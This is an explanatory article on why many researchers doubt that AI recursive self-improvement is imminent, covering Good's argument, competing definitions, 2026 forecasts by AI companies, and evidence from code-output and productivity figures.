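# Skepticism about imminent AI self-improvement: the critics' arguments and the record of similar predictions

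## What is being predicted and what the doubters deny

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems build better AI systems, which are in turn better at building the next ones. For decades the idea was discussed mostly in popular books, internet forums and a little philosophy. In 2026 the leading AI companies began to write about it as something they might soon bring about. In June, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the essay *When AI builds itself*, in which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote that AI able to design its own successor did not yet exist and was not inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions were prepared for. In September, 22 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Microsoft, went further in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026). They judged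 AI on track to automate most AI research within a few years and wrote that this could set off an intelligence explosion, meaning self-improvement strong enough that each round of progress comes faster than the last, quickly leading to systems far beyond human ability.

Many mathematicians, computer scientists and economists doubt that AI self-improvement is imminent. Some of the disagreement is about facts, but much of it comes from people using the same words for different predictions.

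### Good's argument

The core argument is older than any of these companies. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, guessed that the first machine to outthink people would contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and that ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones. I. J. Good was a statistician, and his reasoning on this point takes up only a few sentences. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rebuilt it as a formal philosophical argument. In a simpler form it runs:

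1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So the ultraintelligent machine can design a machine better than itself.
4. That better machine can repeat the step, and so can each of its successors.
5. Conclusion: there will be an intelligence explosion, and machines will leave human intelligence far behind.

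Premise 1 assumes that such a machine is possible (Good expected one by 2000) and that intelligence can be compared across people and machines. Premise 2 is obviously true of the design work alone. But developing a new machine also takes chips, electricity and time for its designers' experiments to finish, and intelligence can't directly replace any of these.

The reasoning behind step 3 is that if people built the machine, and it is a better designer than people, then it can design something better than anything people can design, and therefore better than itself. This assumes that a cleverer system is better at designing clever systems.

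The argument depends most on premise 4, which Good left unstated, as Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Chalmers calls the underlying assumption the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He thinks this is the best place for an opponent to attack. Intelligence might have a ceiling, each gain might lead to a smaller one, or design skill might not keep pace with intelligence.

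None of the premises includes a timescale, either. Chalmers has to add that the machines will run on hardware much faster than brains to get a fast explosion, and even then he takes "soon after" to mean within decades. He also makes an exception for anything that stops a machine from using its abilities, such as a war, a ban or a lack of inclination.

Good's machine surpasses every person at every intellectual task, but the version debated in 2026 requires only a narrower ability. Chalmers noted that any ability will do if having more of it makes a system better at creating systems with that ability. He suggested programming, while the current candidate is skill at AI research.

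### How developers build a language model

Work on a language model starts with pretraining. Developers have a network with a huge number of adjustable values repeatedly predict the next fragment of text from an enormous collection, while an algorithm adjusts the values to reduce the error. A pretraining run at a leading company can last three months or more.

A pretrained model is good at continuing text but not yet much use as an assistant. Developers make it more useful through post-training. They show the model examples of good answers, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and an algorithm strengthens whatever earned a high score. The score may come from a second model that has learned what human raters prefer. For a verifiable task, which a computer can check automatically, the score may simply depend on whether a program passes its tests.

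Most of the human labor is in the work around these two stages. Researchers rarely try a new idea in a full run first, so they test a change to the data or the learning method in small experiments and guess from the results how it will behave at full size. They also test each candidate model and have to decide whether a higher score means the model is better overall or only better at the test.

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of a July 2025 expert workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides this labor roughly into engineering and science. Engineers write the code for experiments, watch the runs for crashes, look for bugs and assemble data. Scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret odd results and decide which ideas get computing power. At first, AI was most useful for engineering.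 One employee of a leading company told the workshop that he had used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for reinforcement learning, far more than he could have made himself.

By June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude could match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but still had large gaps in choosing what to aim for. The missing ability is research judgment, which means choosing worthwhile questions, deciding what evidence would settle them and abandoning failing approaches.

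Counting the tasks that AI has taken over can mislead, because the tasks differ so much in difficulty. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains language models, argued in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* (March 2026) that over 90 percent of the challenge in post-training lies in the last one to three percent of performance, where the developer has to improve the model on one measure without making it worse elsewhere. Some steps, such as waiting for a long training run to finish, involve hardly any labor for AI to replace.

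### Five claims and one laboratory

Predictions about this process usually contain some mixture of five claims:

1. AI helps researchers.
2. AI does most AI research.
3. The help compounds from one generation of models to the next.
4. Progress accelerates without limit.
5. This happens within a few years.

Evidence for one of these may not support the next, though people often present it as if it does. For example, suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers and releases one new model a year.

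Suppose a laboratory buys a coding assistant. Coding used to fill 40 percent of the working week and now takes almost no time, so the staff finish the same research in 60 percent of the hours and their output rises by about two thirds. That is a large uplift, which means how much more a researcher achieves with AI help than without it. But people still do the other 60 percent of the old work, including making all the decisions, so AI is not doing most of the research.

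Some years on, the models do 90 percent of the work and the laboratory releases a new one every three months. Each is better than the last at translation and medical questions, which is what customers pay for, but no better at AI research. So the laboratory speeds up once and then stays at one model a quarter. In *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey of the technical literature, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) stress that a more capable system is not necessarily better at producing further improvements.

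A laboratory's pace of research can level off even if each model is a better researcher than its predecessor. Chalmers illustrates diminishing returns with gains of 10 percent, then 5 percent, then 2.5 percent. If successive models raised the laboratory's pace by these amounts, and the gains compounded but kept halving, the pace would level off about 21 percent above where it began.

An explosion requires that the gains not fade like this. Roughly, each doubling of cumulative research effort has to more than double the software's efficiency. Even then, "without limit" is shorthand for the serious claim, which is that progress keeps accelerating until the systems are far beyond human ability. Ord, who studies the mathematics of such loops, is not sure that anyone in the field expects literally infinite progress.

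Finally, the laboratory might get its explosion, but later than predicted. If the first generation takes twelve years and each later one takes three quarters as long as the one before, the first six models take 39 years and the next six take seven. Progress accelerates from the start, but a forecast of "within a few years" is still badly wrong.

Anthropic's own scenarios differ on some of the same points. In the first, progress stalls and society absorbs the AI it already has. In the second, AI does much of the development work and the gains compound, while people still set directions and judge results. In the third, AI systems build their successors. The company thinks it is probably heading into the second, and it reports a bottleneck that could keep it there, which is that its models write code faster than its people can review it. So even a company that warns loudly about recursive self-improvement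 does not claim that the explosion is coming, and its firmest evidence is about the help AI gives researchers.

### What authors mean by "recursive self-improvement"

In *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (June 2026), the economist Tom Cunningham collected the terms that writers since Good have used for AI self-improvement. He found that most were used only once. "Recursive self-improvement" did catch on, but writers use it with several meanings.

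In the older picture, a single machine improves itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2007 of a "seed AI" designed to understand and modify itself. Recent authors mostly describe a whole laboratory, in which AI agents, people, automatic tests and data centers together produce the next model. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states that the self-improvement loop need not consist of one AI rewriting its own code, and that growing AI participation in research does not by itself show that a loop exists.

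Definitions also differ in how much of the outcome they include. Cunningham quotes a 2026 paper by Tom Davidson and three economists in which recursive self-improvement "creates a feedback loop leading to an 'intelligence explosion'". Anyone who accepts the term in that sense has already accepted that self-improvement leads to an explosion. Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder, separates a "maximalist" version, in which an AI is smart enough to design its successor autonomously, from a "prosaic" one, in which AI laboratories become more productive at a compounding rate. Four definitions from 2026 show how much the choice of definition matters.

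| Definition | Who does the work | What must happen to the pace | Under way in autumn 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | Any mix, from almost all human to all AI | Anything, including gains that fizzle out | Yes |
| Clark's "prosaic" version | People and AI together | A compounding speed-up | Disputed |
| Anthropic | AI alone, from design to finished successor | Nothing specified | No |
| Interconnects | Models in a closed loop | Each gain larger than the last, with no loss of efficiency | No |

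Lambert therefore denies recursive self-improvement while describing a process that Ord would call by that name. Other apparent contradictions also come from different definitions. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats some version of the loop as already operating, based on the speed-ups that AI companies report. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, find that no deployed system has convincingly achieved recursive self-improvement, but they mean a "strong" form in which the system improves its own capacity to improve, so both papers can be right.

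Academic use of the term "self-improvement" adds to the confusion. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, sorted 1,250 recent papers on self-improving systems and found that nearly all of them study bounded improvement, in which a system gets better against a fixed outside test and people audit the results. Growth in the number of papers about "self-improvement" is therefore weak evidence that anyone has built an AI system that can keep improving itself without people.

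Related terms are also defined inconsistently. Automation of AI research means AI systems doing some or all of the work of AI researchers and engineers, whether or not progress speeds up. Toner and colleagues, however, count any use of AI that accelerates the research. Ajeya Cotra, whom Cunningham also quotes, offers a more precise test, under which AI reaches "parity" in a field when removing the AI systems would slow progress more than removing all the people.

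Chan and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" only for an acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses the "software-driven" form of the term for any loop that keeps accelerating progress without growth in computing power or the number of human researchers. A slight but self-sustaining acceleration would meet the second definition but not the first.

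### What "imminent" has meant

When Chalmers wrote that human-level AI would come "before long", he defined this as within centuries. The predictions made in 2026 are for the next two or three years. Clark estimated a chance of at least 60 percent that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). OpenAI aims to have a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Chan and colleagues tentatively extrapolate from recent trends that AI systems will complete months-long research projects by mid-2028.

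All of these dates are for automation. Even if Clark's forecast comes true and a model trains its successor unaided, the successor could arrive no sooner than it would have with people in charge. When a headline pairs "2028" with "intelligence explosion", the forecaster may have given that date only for automation.

### Three kinds of skeptic

Some skeptics deny that AI self-improvement of this kind is possible. Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose argued that no computer could reproduce human thinking, which would undercut Good's first premise. Others accept that very intelligent machines could exist but reject the step in which each machine designs a better one. Both positions concern what could happen at any date, so statistics on how much code AI writes hardly bear on them. Chalmers replies to the first group that the argument needs only systems that behave intelligently, whatever goes on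 inside them and whether or not they are ordinary computers. The narrower argument of 2026 is even harder for these skeptics to rebut, because an AI might be excellent at AI research without reproducing human thought.

Lambert denies the predicted speed of AI self-improvement. He accepts that models are now central to building models, and he expects momentous and destabilizing changes within a few years. But he expects progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight, because friction grows with scale. He argues that one researcher can usefully direct three or four AI agents, but few people could think up 300 or 400 tasks for agents every day, and he expects models to run into the same problem. His forecast will be wrong if several generations of models in a row each arrive faster than the last without matching growth in staff and computing power. His case would also weaken if models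 acquired the judgment to set worthwhile tasks for one another.

A third group finds the evidence insufficient. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, took this view in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* (June 2026). He thinks the growing amount of code written by AI suggests that the technology is helpful but not "a great leap". He rejects the inference that an explosion will follow because AI is helpful today. He makes no prediction about the pace of progress: "Maybe things will speed up; maybe it won't." Neither a later acceleration nor a plateau would therefore settle whether he is right.

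Chan and colleagues, on the other side, concede much of Giansiracusa's point about the evidence. They call their own evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed, and they say that productivity gains have not yet reached the level an explosion would need. But they think the stakes justify preparing before the matter is settled, whereas Giansiracusa sees no cause for concern. His conclusion needs more support than a lack of proof, because an unproven claim can still be fairly probable.

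Toner and colleagues found that the workshop's participants started from different assumptions about how AI research works, and that new data might therefore not resolve their disagreement. If AI's share of the work rose to 90 percent, someone who thinks of research as a long list of tasks would conclude that it was almost fully automated, but someone who thinks progress depends on a few good decisions would ask whether people or AI were making them.

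## The predictions of 2026 and how far people believe them

### Anthropic's warning of June 2026

Anthropic's June essay, which set off much of the year's public argument, contains no date for recursive self-improvement. It includes a short history of the company's working methods, and the last stage, in which Claude builds and trains its own successors, is labeled "20XX?".

The company did give dates for a more modest prediction, about the length of the tasks that models can complete. METR, an organization that tests AI models, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would need to do it, and counts a model as having reached a given length when it succeeds at such tasks half the time. Anthropic wrote that this length had been doubling about every four months, up from a previous rate of once every seven months, and that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 12 hours. At three doublings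 a year, 12 hours would become 96, or more than two working weeks, so Anthropic projected that in 2027 models could be doing tasks that take a person weeks.

A model that can finish a two-week task half the time is still some way from one that can design its successor. Anthropic concedes that it is "genuinely unclear" whether today's methods can give a model the research judgment that Claude lacks. But it argues that this may matter less than it seems, because big new ideas, such as the Transformer (the network design behind today's leading models), arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly make something larger, see what breaks and fix it, and Claude is good at this work. Anthropic concludes that even if Claude never learns to choose problems well, a conservative reading of the evidence implies "compounding acceleration".

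This argument does not support the word "compounding." If choosing directions used to take 5 percent of researchers' time and AI now does everything else, people can direct up to twenty times as much research, but that speed-up would happen only once. To go faster still, AI would have to accomplish more with each human decision or make some of the decisions itself. On Anthropic's less conservative reading, models will learn to do this, since they have already learned other things that once seemed out of reach, such as explaining why a joke is funny.

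The essay includes many caveats. Anthropic warned that its figures for code output almost certainly overstate the gain in productivity. In March it had asked 130 of its research staff how much they produced with its newest model compared with using no AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. It also listed reasons progress might stall: more data and computing power might not produce good judgment, chips or electricity might run short, or an outside shock might cut the supply of either.

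Anthropic thinks a stall is unlikely because every ability it can measure has kept improving along the same curve. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, since a trend that is about to flatten can look just like one that will continue. Anthropic also says that its exponential curves may turn out to be S-shaped.

Anthropic proposed that the world should have the option of slowing or pausing the development of the most advanced AI, and it expects it would take part if the other leading developers did so in a way that outsiders could verify. Several well-funded laboratories in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. The company cited the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a precedent, but noted that such arrangements took decades to build and that a training run is far easier to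 hide than a missile silo. One company could pause on its own, but Anthropic thinks this would mostly change who was in the lead. The conditions for a joint pause don't yet exist, so for now the proposal commits Anthropic only to research and meetings.

### The dates and what they are for

A month before the essay, Jack Clark estimated a chance of at least 60 percent that AI research and development would happen with no human involvement by the end of 2028. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) did not expect this in 2026 and gave it a 30 percent chance for 2027. He thought it would take longer because AI research needs some creativity and unorthodox thinking, which AI had not shown "in a transformative and major way" by May 2026.

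Clark describes the event in two ways. Near the start it is a system that "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor". Near the end it is a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, that can autonomously train a successor version of itself. These aren't quite the same, since repeating a known training process is easier than designing a better one. Both descriptions concern what a system could do, and a company might have such a system without ever letting it work alone. So people could easily disagree in January 2029 about whether the forecast had come true. Clark thinks a smaller model might train its successor from start to finish before a frontier model does, within a year or two.

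Clark built his case from public benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI systems. He accepts that each has flaws and relies on the overall trend. He concludes that AI can already automate much of AI engineering, perhaps all of it, but that it is unclear how much of the research it can automate. His forecast therefore assumes that uncreative systems can still advance the field by doing its routine work, though more slowly than creative ones would. If the forecast has not come true by the end of 2028, he says, the current approach will have shown a fundamental deficiency that only human invention can fix. But a forecast made at 60 percent should fail four times in ten, so one miss would be weak evidence of such a deficiency.

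OpenAI's date of March 2028 is a target, and the event is less demanding than the one Clark forecasts. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on September 6, reports that by the company's own measurements it had met its earlier goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The "automated AI researcher" due in March 2028 would also work under human supervision. OpenAI could therefore meet its target on time, and Clark's forecast, which involves no people in the process, could still fail nine months later. OpenAI says it is making strong progress but gives no probability of meeting the target.

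OpenAI also cautioned that research as a whole would probably speed up less than its individual measurements suggested. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the company's agents produce more than three days of research output for each day that its researchers work. But OpenAI's published figure was for running time, not output. It reported 3.1 eight-hour days of agent running time for every day of human labor, and a failed run counts as much toward that figure as a successful run of the same length.

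OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), went further on the same day. He wrote in *An Alien Mind* that internal results gave him "a strong expectation" that the current speed of progress could be sustained into recursive self-improvement. He expects the systems of the next few years to drive more and more of their own development. People outside OpenAI can't check those results. His forecast assumes that AI development stays on its current path, which he hopes it won't quite do. He wrote that no laboratory has solved alignment (getting AI to try to do the right thing by human standards) or monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. He expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common.

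If he gets his wish, recursive self-improvement could come later than the technology alone would allow, and the delay would not show that the skeptics had been right about the technology. But a partial slowdown may delay it less than it appears to. When OpenAI tightened security around its Astra model in August, the computing power it gave to training experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent in a week. Work on other models took up about 85 percent of the freed computing power.

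Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, told a summit in Berkeley at the start of August that recursive self-improvement is a "key part of the investment thesis" behind the industry's spending, according to Efrati, in *Google DeepMind Exec Says Unprecedented Capex Is Actually a Bet On 'RSI'*. *谷歌DeepMind高管：AI千亿资本支出是人类史上最大科学赌注*, by 鲍 for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, reports that Sekhon thought self-improvement would more likely than not arrive within the next few years, though he admitted that current technology was far from it. It also reports that Oriol Vinyals, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, both suggested 2027 or 2028 on a panel at the same summit.

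*Beyond Superintelligence* (2026) reports that Vinyals left later that month with three prominent colleagues, including Jeff Dean, to found Discovery Loop. The company plans to use its automated research system on its own AI designs first, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026).

In Google DeepMind's latest statement, an interview published on November 29, its chief Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent progress and faster releases, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The process described there is AI *assisting* scientists in designing, training and debugging the next models. Sekhon had said in August that companies could already do roughly this, and he called it a precursor. The two statements are therefore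 compatible, and the November one does not show that full recursive self-improvement arrived in between.

### What the doubters doubt

Very few of the researchers who publicly doubted these forecasts rejected all of them. Most of the doubters below appear in Scientific American, in the Associated Press explainer *What is recursive self-improvement?* (Fortune, 2026), or in *RSI Is the New AGI*, a newsletter article from the AI education company DeepLearning.AI. The table also includes two Meta researchers, Weston and Foerster, who write in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025) that they would rather build AI that does research with people.

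| Who | Field or position | What they doubt | What they said |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noah Giansiracusa | Mathematics, Bentley University | That AI's present usefulness points to an explosion | AI-written code is helpful, but no great leap |
| John Thickstun | Computer science, Cornell University | That models have made big leaps in improving models | Such efforts have so far brought minor improvements |
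| Nathan Lambert | Trains language models | That progress will keep accelerating | Friction grows with scale |
| Matthew Barnett | Co-founder of the startup Mechanize | That the loop can run freely | Data and computing power are bottlenecks |
| Arun Rao | Adjunct professor, UCLA | The timing | It will take longer than Anthropic expects |
| Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster | AI research, Meta | That full self-improvement is close | It "may take time to fully achieve" |
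| Miles Brundage | AI policy | How confident others are | He is less convinced than some of his peers |
| Mark Riedl | Computing, Georgia Institute of Technology | The companies' way of talking about it | They are jumping on a "hype train" |

In these remarks, no one denies that AI helps researchers. Thickstun says that a kind of recursive self-improvement has been going on for years, because people use each generation of models to write code for the next. His doubt is about the results up to September 2026, and new results could change it. Rao's remark implies that the journey has an end, but it is hard to test because neither he nor Anthropic had given a date.

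The last two rows are the least useful for judging the forecast itself. Brundage's remark includes no reason, and Riedl's is about promotion, but a company can exaggerate something that will still happen.

Several of the doubts rest on the gap between today's systems and a self-improving one. The newsletter's own view is that recursive self-improvement is distant and probably needs a number of breakthroughs. Sekhon also sees a large gap but expects it to close within a few years. Predicting a date requires an estimate of how fast the gap is shrinking as well as how large it is, and Sekhon's view of the speed differs from the newsletter's.

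### What AI researchers told interviewers

Press quotations show which doubts exist but not how common they are. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) provides the closest look at researchers' opinions on this exact subject. It draws on interviews with the 25 researchers who agreed to take part, out of 182 invited. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each.

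The interviewers gave participants a strong definition of "intelligence explosion", in which the process eventually sustains itself without people. Only two of the 25 participants clearly dismissed the premise that AI could achieve recursive self-improvement, and 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Yet 16 of the interviews contained technical doubts about explosive growth, so at least 11 participants must have both named the risk and raised such doubts.

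Fifteen participants distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected coming up with ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them thought instead that AI could easily produce plenty of ideas, and that the hard part would be telling the good ones from the bad.

These numbers don't measure what share of AI researchers in general believes in self-improvement. Field and colleagues found seven participants by searching for papers on topics such as "recursive self-improvement", eight through conference workshops, several on closely related subjects, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. People who work on an idea are more likely to take it seriously, and those who think it silly may not want to spend an hour on it. The researchers did look for critics, and they make no claim about a consensus. Anthropic's model Claude classified the participants'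 positions for some of the results, including how seriously they took the risk. The researchers collected these views before the companies' statements of 2026, so some participants may have changed their minds since.

The interviews are more useful for comparing companies with universities. Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research through steady improvements. Academics were more divided, and several expected major obstacles. One former company researcher explained the difference by saying that people inside had watched earlier objections turn out to be false. A professor said that skepticism is part of academic culture, where people who don't criticize seem uninformed. Others pointed out that believers tend to leave universities for the companies, and skeptics added that the companies have investors to impress.

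Outsiders should move toward the company researchers' view if those researchers are more confident because they have seen better evidence, but their agreement adds little if the companies simply attract people who were already confident. Researchers who have left are a partial test, since they had access to the same evidence and may no longer have the same incentives. Their views on the path were mixed, but there were only four of them.

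People in this debate often cite an older and broader survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025) reported in March 2025 that over three quarters of respondents thought "scaling up current approaches" was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence, or AI at least as capable as people. Respondents who doubted scaling could still have expected human-level AI soon by some other route. A system well short of general intelligence might also automate much of AI research, and even help find the missing approach. The survey is therefore good evidence that academics doubted a popular strategy in early 2025, but much weaker evidence about self-improvement by 2028.

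Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down the arguments that guests made on Lex Fridman's interview podcast. They compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about whether AI threatens human existence, and found that 82 percent had incompatible conclusions. The speakers rarely disagreed about present facts, so better information about the present might not bring the two sides together. They differed over what would happen next and what would cause it. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy agreed about the current state of the technology, but not about how fast its abilities will grow or whether people could recover from a failure.

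The pattern matches what Toner and colleagues found at their workshop on automated AI research, although podcast guests are an unusual group and their debate was about extinction rather than self-improvement.

### Worry, distrust and disbelief

People often hold one of these attitudes without the others: fear of AI, distrust of the companies that make it, and disbelief in their forecasts. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, believes the forecast and is frightened by it. He told the Associated Press that the companies are getting closer to full autonomy, and he called this probably "the worst idea in the history of humanity", as Fortune reported.

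Giansiracusa is almost his opposite, neither convinced nor worried. He also told Scientific American that he did not think Anthropic's call for a slowdown was genuine, and he put the chance of any slowdown at zero. That last judgment is about politics and competition, not whether AI can improve itself, so someone who expected an intelligence explosion in 2028 could share it.

Others combine these attitudes differently. Kristian Kersting of the Technical University of Darmstadt suspected in 2025 that companies were using talk of danger to make others depend on them. But he also told Barfield that he could understand the fears, although he thought computers would take a long time to match human intelligence, if they ever did. He worried more about the harm AI was already doing, such as discrimination. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, saw both "some marketing" and "a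 lot of very sincere beliefs" in Anthropic's essay, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*.

Opinion polls about AI mostly measure worry. In October 2026 AP-NORC, the polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, published *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. It found that 64 percent of US adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, while 8 percent said too slowly. The 64 percent may include both people who expect superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, and people who think the companies are exaggerating but dislike what chatbots are doing to schools or jobs.

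*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, November 2026) cites a September Quinnipiac University poll in which 73 percent of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. That suggests most of them did not regard the danger as pure fantasy. But people can reasonably be concerned about an outcome they consider unlikely, just as they insure their homes against fires they don't expect, and AI could threaten survival without ever improving itself. The question also does not cover whether respondents trust the companies. To find out how many people believe the forecasts of 2026, a pollster would have to ask how likely they think it is that an AI system will design its own successor by a stated year.

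## Does AI-written code show that AI is improving itself?

The evidence that AI companies cite most often for self-improvement is the amount of their code that AI now writes. Getting from there to self-improvement takes several steps:

1. AI writes most of the company's code.
2. So the company produces more useful software.
3. So its researchers get more research done.
4. So its models improve faster than they used to.
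5. So AI is improving AI, and each better model will speed up work on the next.

Critics object to every step after the first. The extra code may not be worth much. Coding is only one part of research, and the other parts may limit how fast research moves. Researchers who say AI has made them much faster may be mistaken. And if the models are improving faster, something other than AI could be responsible.

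### How Anthropic counts its code

Anthropic has published the most figures of this kind. The spring figures below are from Anthropic's June essay. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026) reported the September and third-quarter figures from a securities filing. The August estimate is from Anthropic's September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development.

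| Figure | Period | How Anthropic obtained it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude wrote over 80 percent of the code | May 2026 | Share of all code merged into the company's codebase |
| 8 times as much code per engineer per day as in 2024 | Second quarter of 2026 | Lines merged, divided by the number of people who had contributed code in the past twelve months |
| Claude wrote over 90 percent of the code | September 2026 | Share of code contributions, as stated in the filing |
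| Over 45 times as much code per engineer per day as in 2024 | Third quarter of 2026 | Code contributed per engineer, as stated in the filing |
| Claude led 26 percent of AI research and development work | August 2026 | Estimate using ratings by Anthropic's own models |

AI's share of the code can approach 100 percent without anyone getting more done. If an engineer used to type a program and now spends just as long describing it to Claude and checking the result, AI's share has gone from 0 to 100 percent with no gain in output. The share was also near 100 percent by May, so it could hardly rise over the summer, when code per engineer went from 8 times the 2024 level to more than 45 times.

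The 26 percent figure is more relevant to whether AI is improving itself because it covers research as well as programming. It was under 1 percent in February. But Claude did this work under human supervision, and the estimate depends on AI models judging who led each piece of work. Anthropic's June figures were also unaudited and came out days after the company filed to go public, as Tom's Hardware pointed out.

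### From more code to more research

Some of the new code does jobs that nobody would have done by hand. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's developer interface by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But Anthropic had never assigned anyone to spend four years on it, presumably because the result wasn't worth that much time. Counting the fixes as four years of extra work would therefore overstate the company's gain.

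Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, tried to work out how much extra research an eightfold increase in code implies. He started from a standard economic formula, the Cobb-Douglas production function:

Research output = (code)^β × (everything else)^(1 − β)

"Everything else" includes thinking, writing and talking to colleagues, and β is the share of working time spent on coding before AI. If coding took half the time and AI helps with nothing else, producing eight times as much code multiplies research output by 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

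Saved time alone can't explain an eightfold increase in code. If every piece of research needed a fixed amount of code, a researcher who spent half the week coding could at most double their research output, and with it their code, even if coding became instant. So the increase means that researchers have found new uses for code, such as experiments they would once have skipped, or that much of the new code is of little use.

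Kwa's formula also assumes an elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily code can replace the rest of a researcher's work and vice versa. He found that this assumption makes little difference to the result. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers will have moved most of their time away from coding. AI must then have made coding over 20 times as fast to produce all that code, and researchers have gained a lot of time for everything else. If code is a good substitute, researchers will be spending most of their time on it, and a speed-up of about five times is enough. In both cases, research output rises to between 2.7 and 3 times its old level.

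The result depends much more on whether a line of code is still as useful as it used to be. In a small sample from an earlier METR trial, programmers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code per task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is longer by a factor near the middle of that range, and AI helps most with the least important code, Kwa's estimate drops to about 2. He also lists barely useful things that people at METR now have AI make, such as a diagram of how all the tasks in a project depend on one another. His central estimate is 2.5, and some of his colleagues disagree with it.

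Even 2.8 times the research labor would not make the models improve 2.8 times as fast, because experiments also need computing power. Kwa cites a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which the speed of research is proportional to labor^0.55 × computing power^0.45. If computing power stays the same, 2.8 times the labor gives about 1.8 times the speed.

### How well people judge their own speed-up

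The best-known evidence that people misjudge AI's effect on their work is a trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. Experienced open-source developers worked on real tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tasks took about 20 percent longer with AI. The developers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster.

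This slowdown is out of date, since the developers used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Yadav noted on the Effective Altruism Forum that they also had years of experience with their projects, which set a high standard for AI to beat. The gap between the developers' estimates and METR's measurements is still relevant because so much later evidence consists of people's own estimates. Kwa thinks part of the gap came from inexperience with AI tools, which would not apply to Anthropic's staff.

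METR began a second trial in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools, but the design no longer worked. Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to do any work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and it could not reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once. Participants also held back tasks on which they expected AI to help a lot. METR concluded that its new estimate was probably a lower bound on the benefit. So there is no up-to-date randomized measurement to compare with the 2025 result, partly because programmers now depend on the tools.

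In May 2026, METR (2026) surveyed people about both the speed and the value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question. This difference is plausible because people who can work faster also take on less important tasks. Looking back, respondents estimated that AI had already raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.3 by March 2025, during the trial in which METR measured a slowdown among a different group of people.

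Anthropic's research staff had reported an even larger gain in March, a fourfold increase in output. Taken literally, according to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, this means Anthropic would do equally well without any AI assistance if every technical employee could do four hours of work, including thinking and meetings, in each hour. Redwood Research considers a gain that large very unlikely. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that by October, staff who answered informal Slack polls put the gain at about 12 times on average. METR gave these answers little weight because people had clicked on them without much thought.

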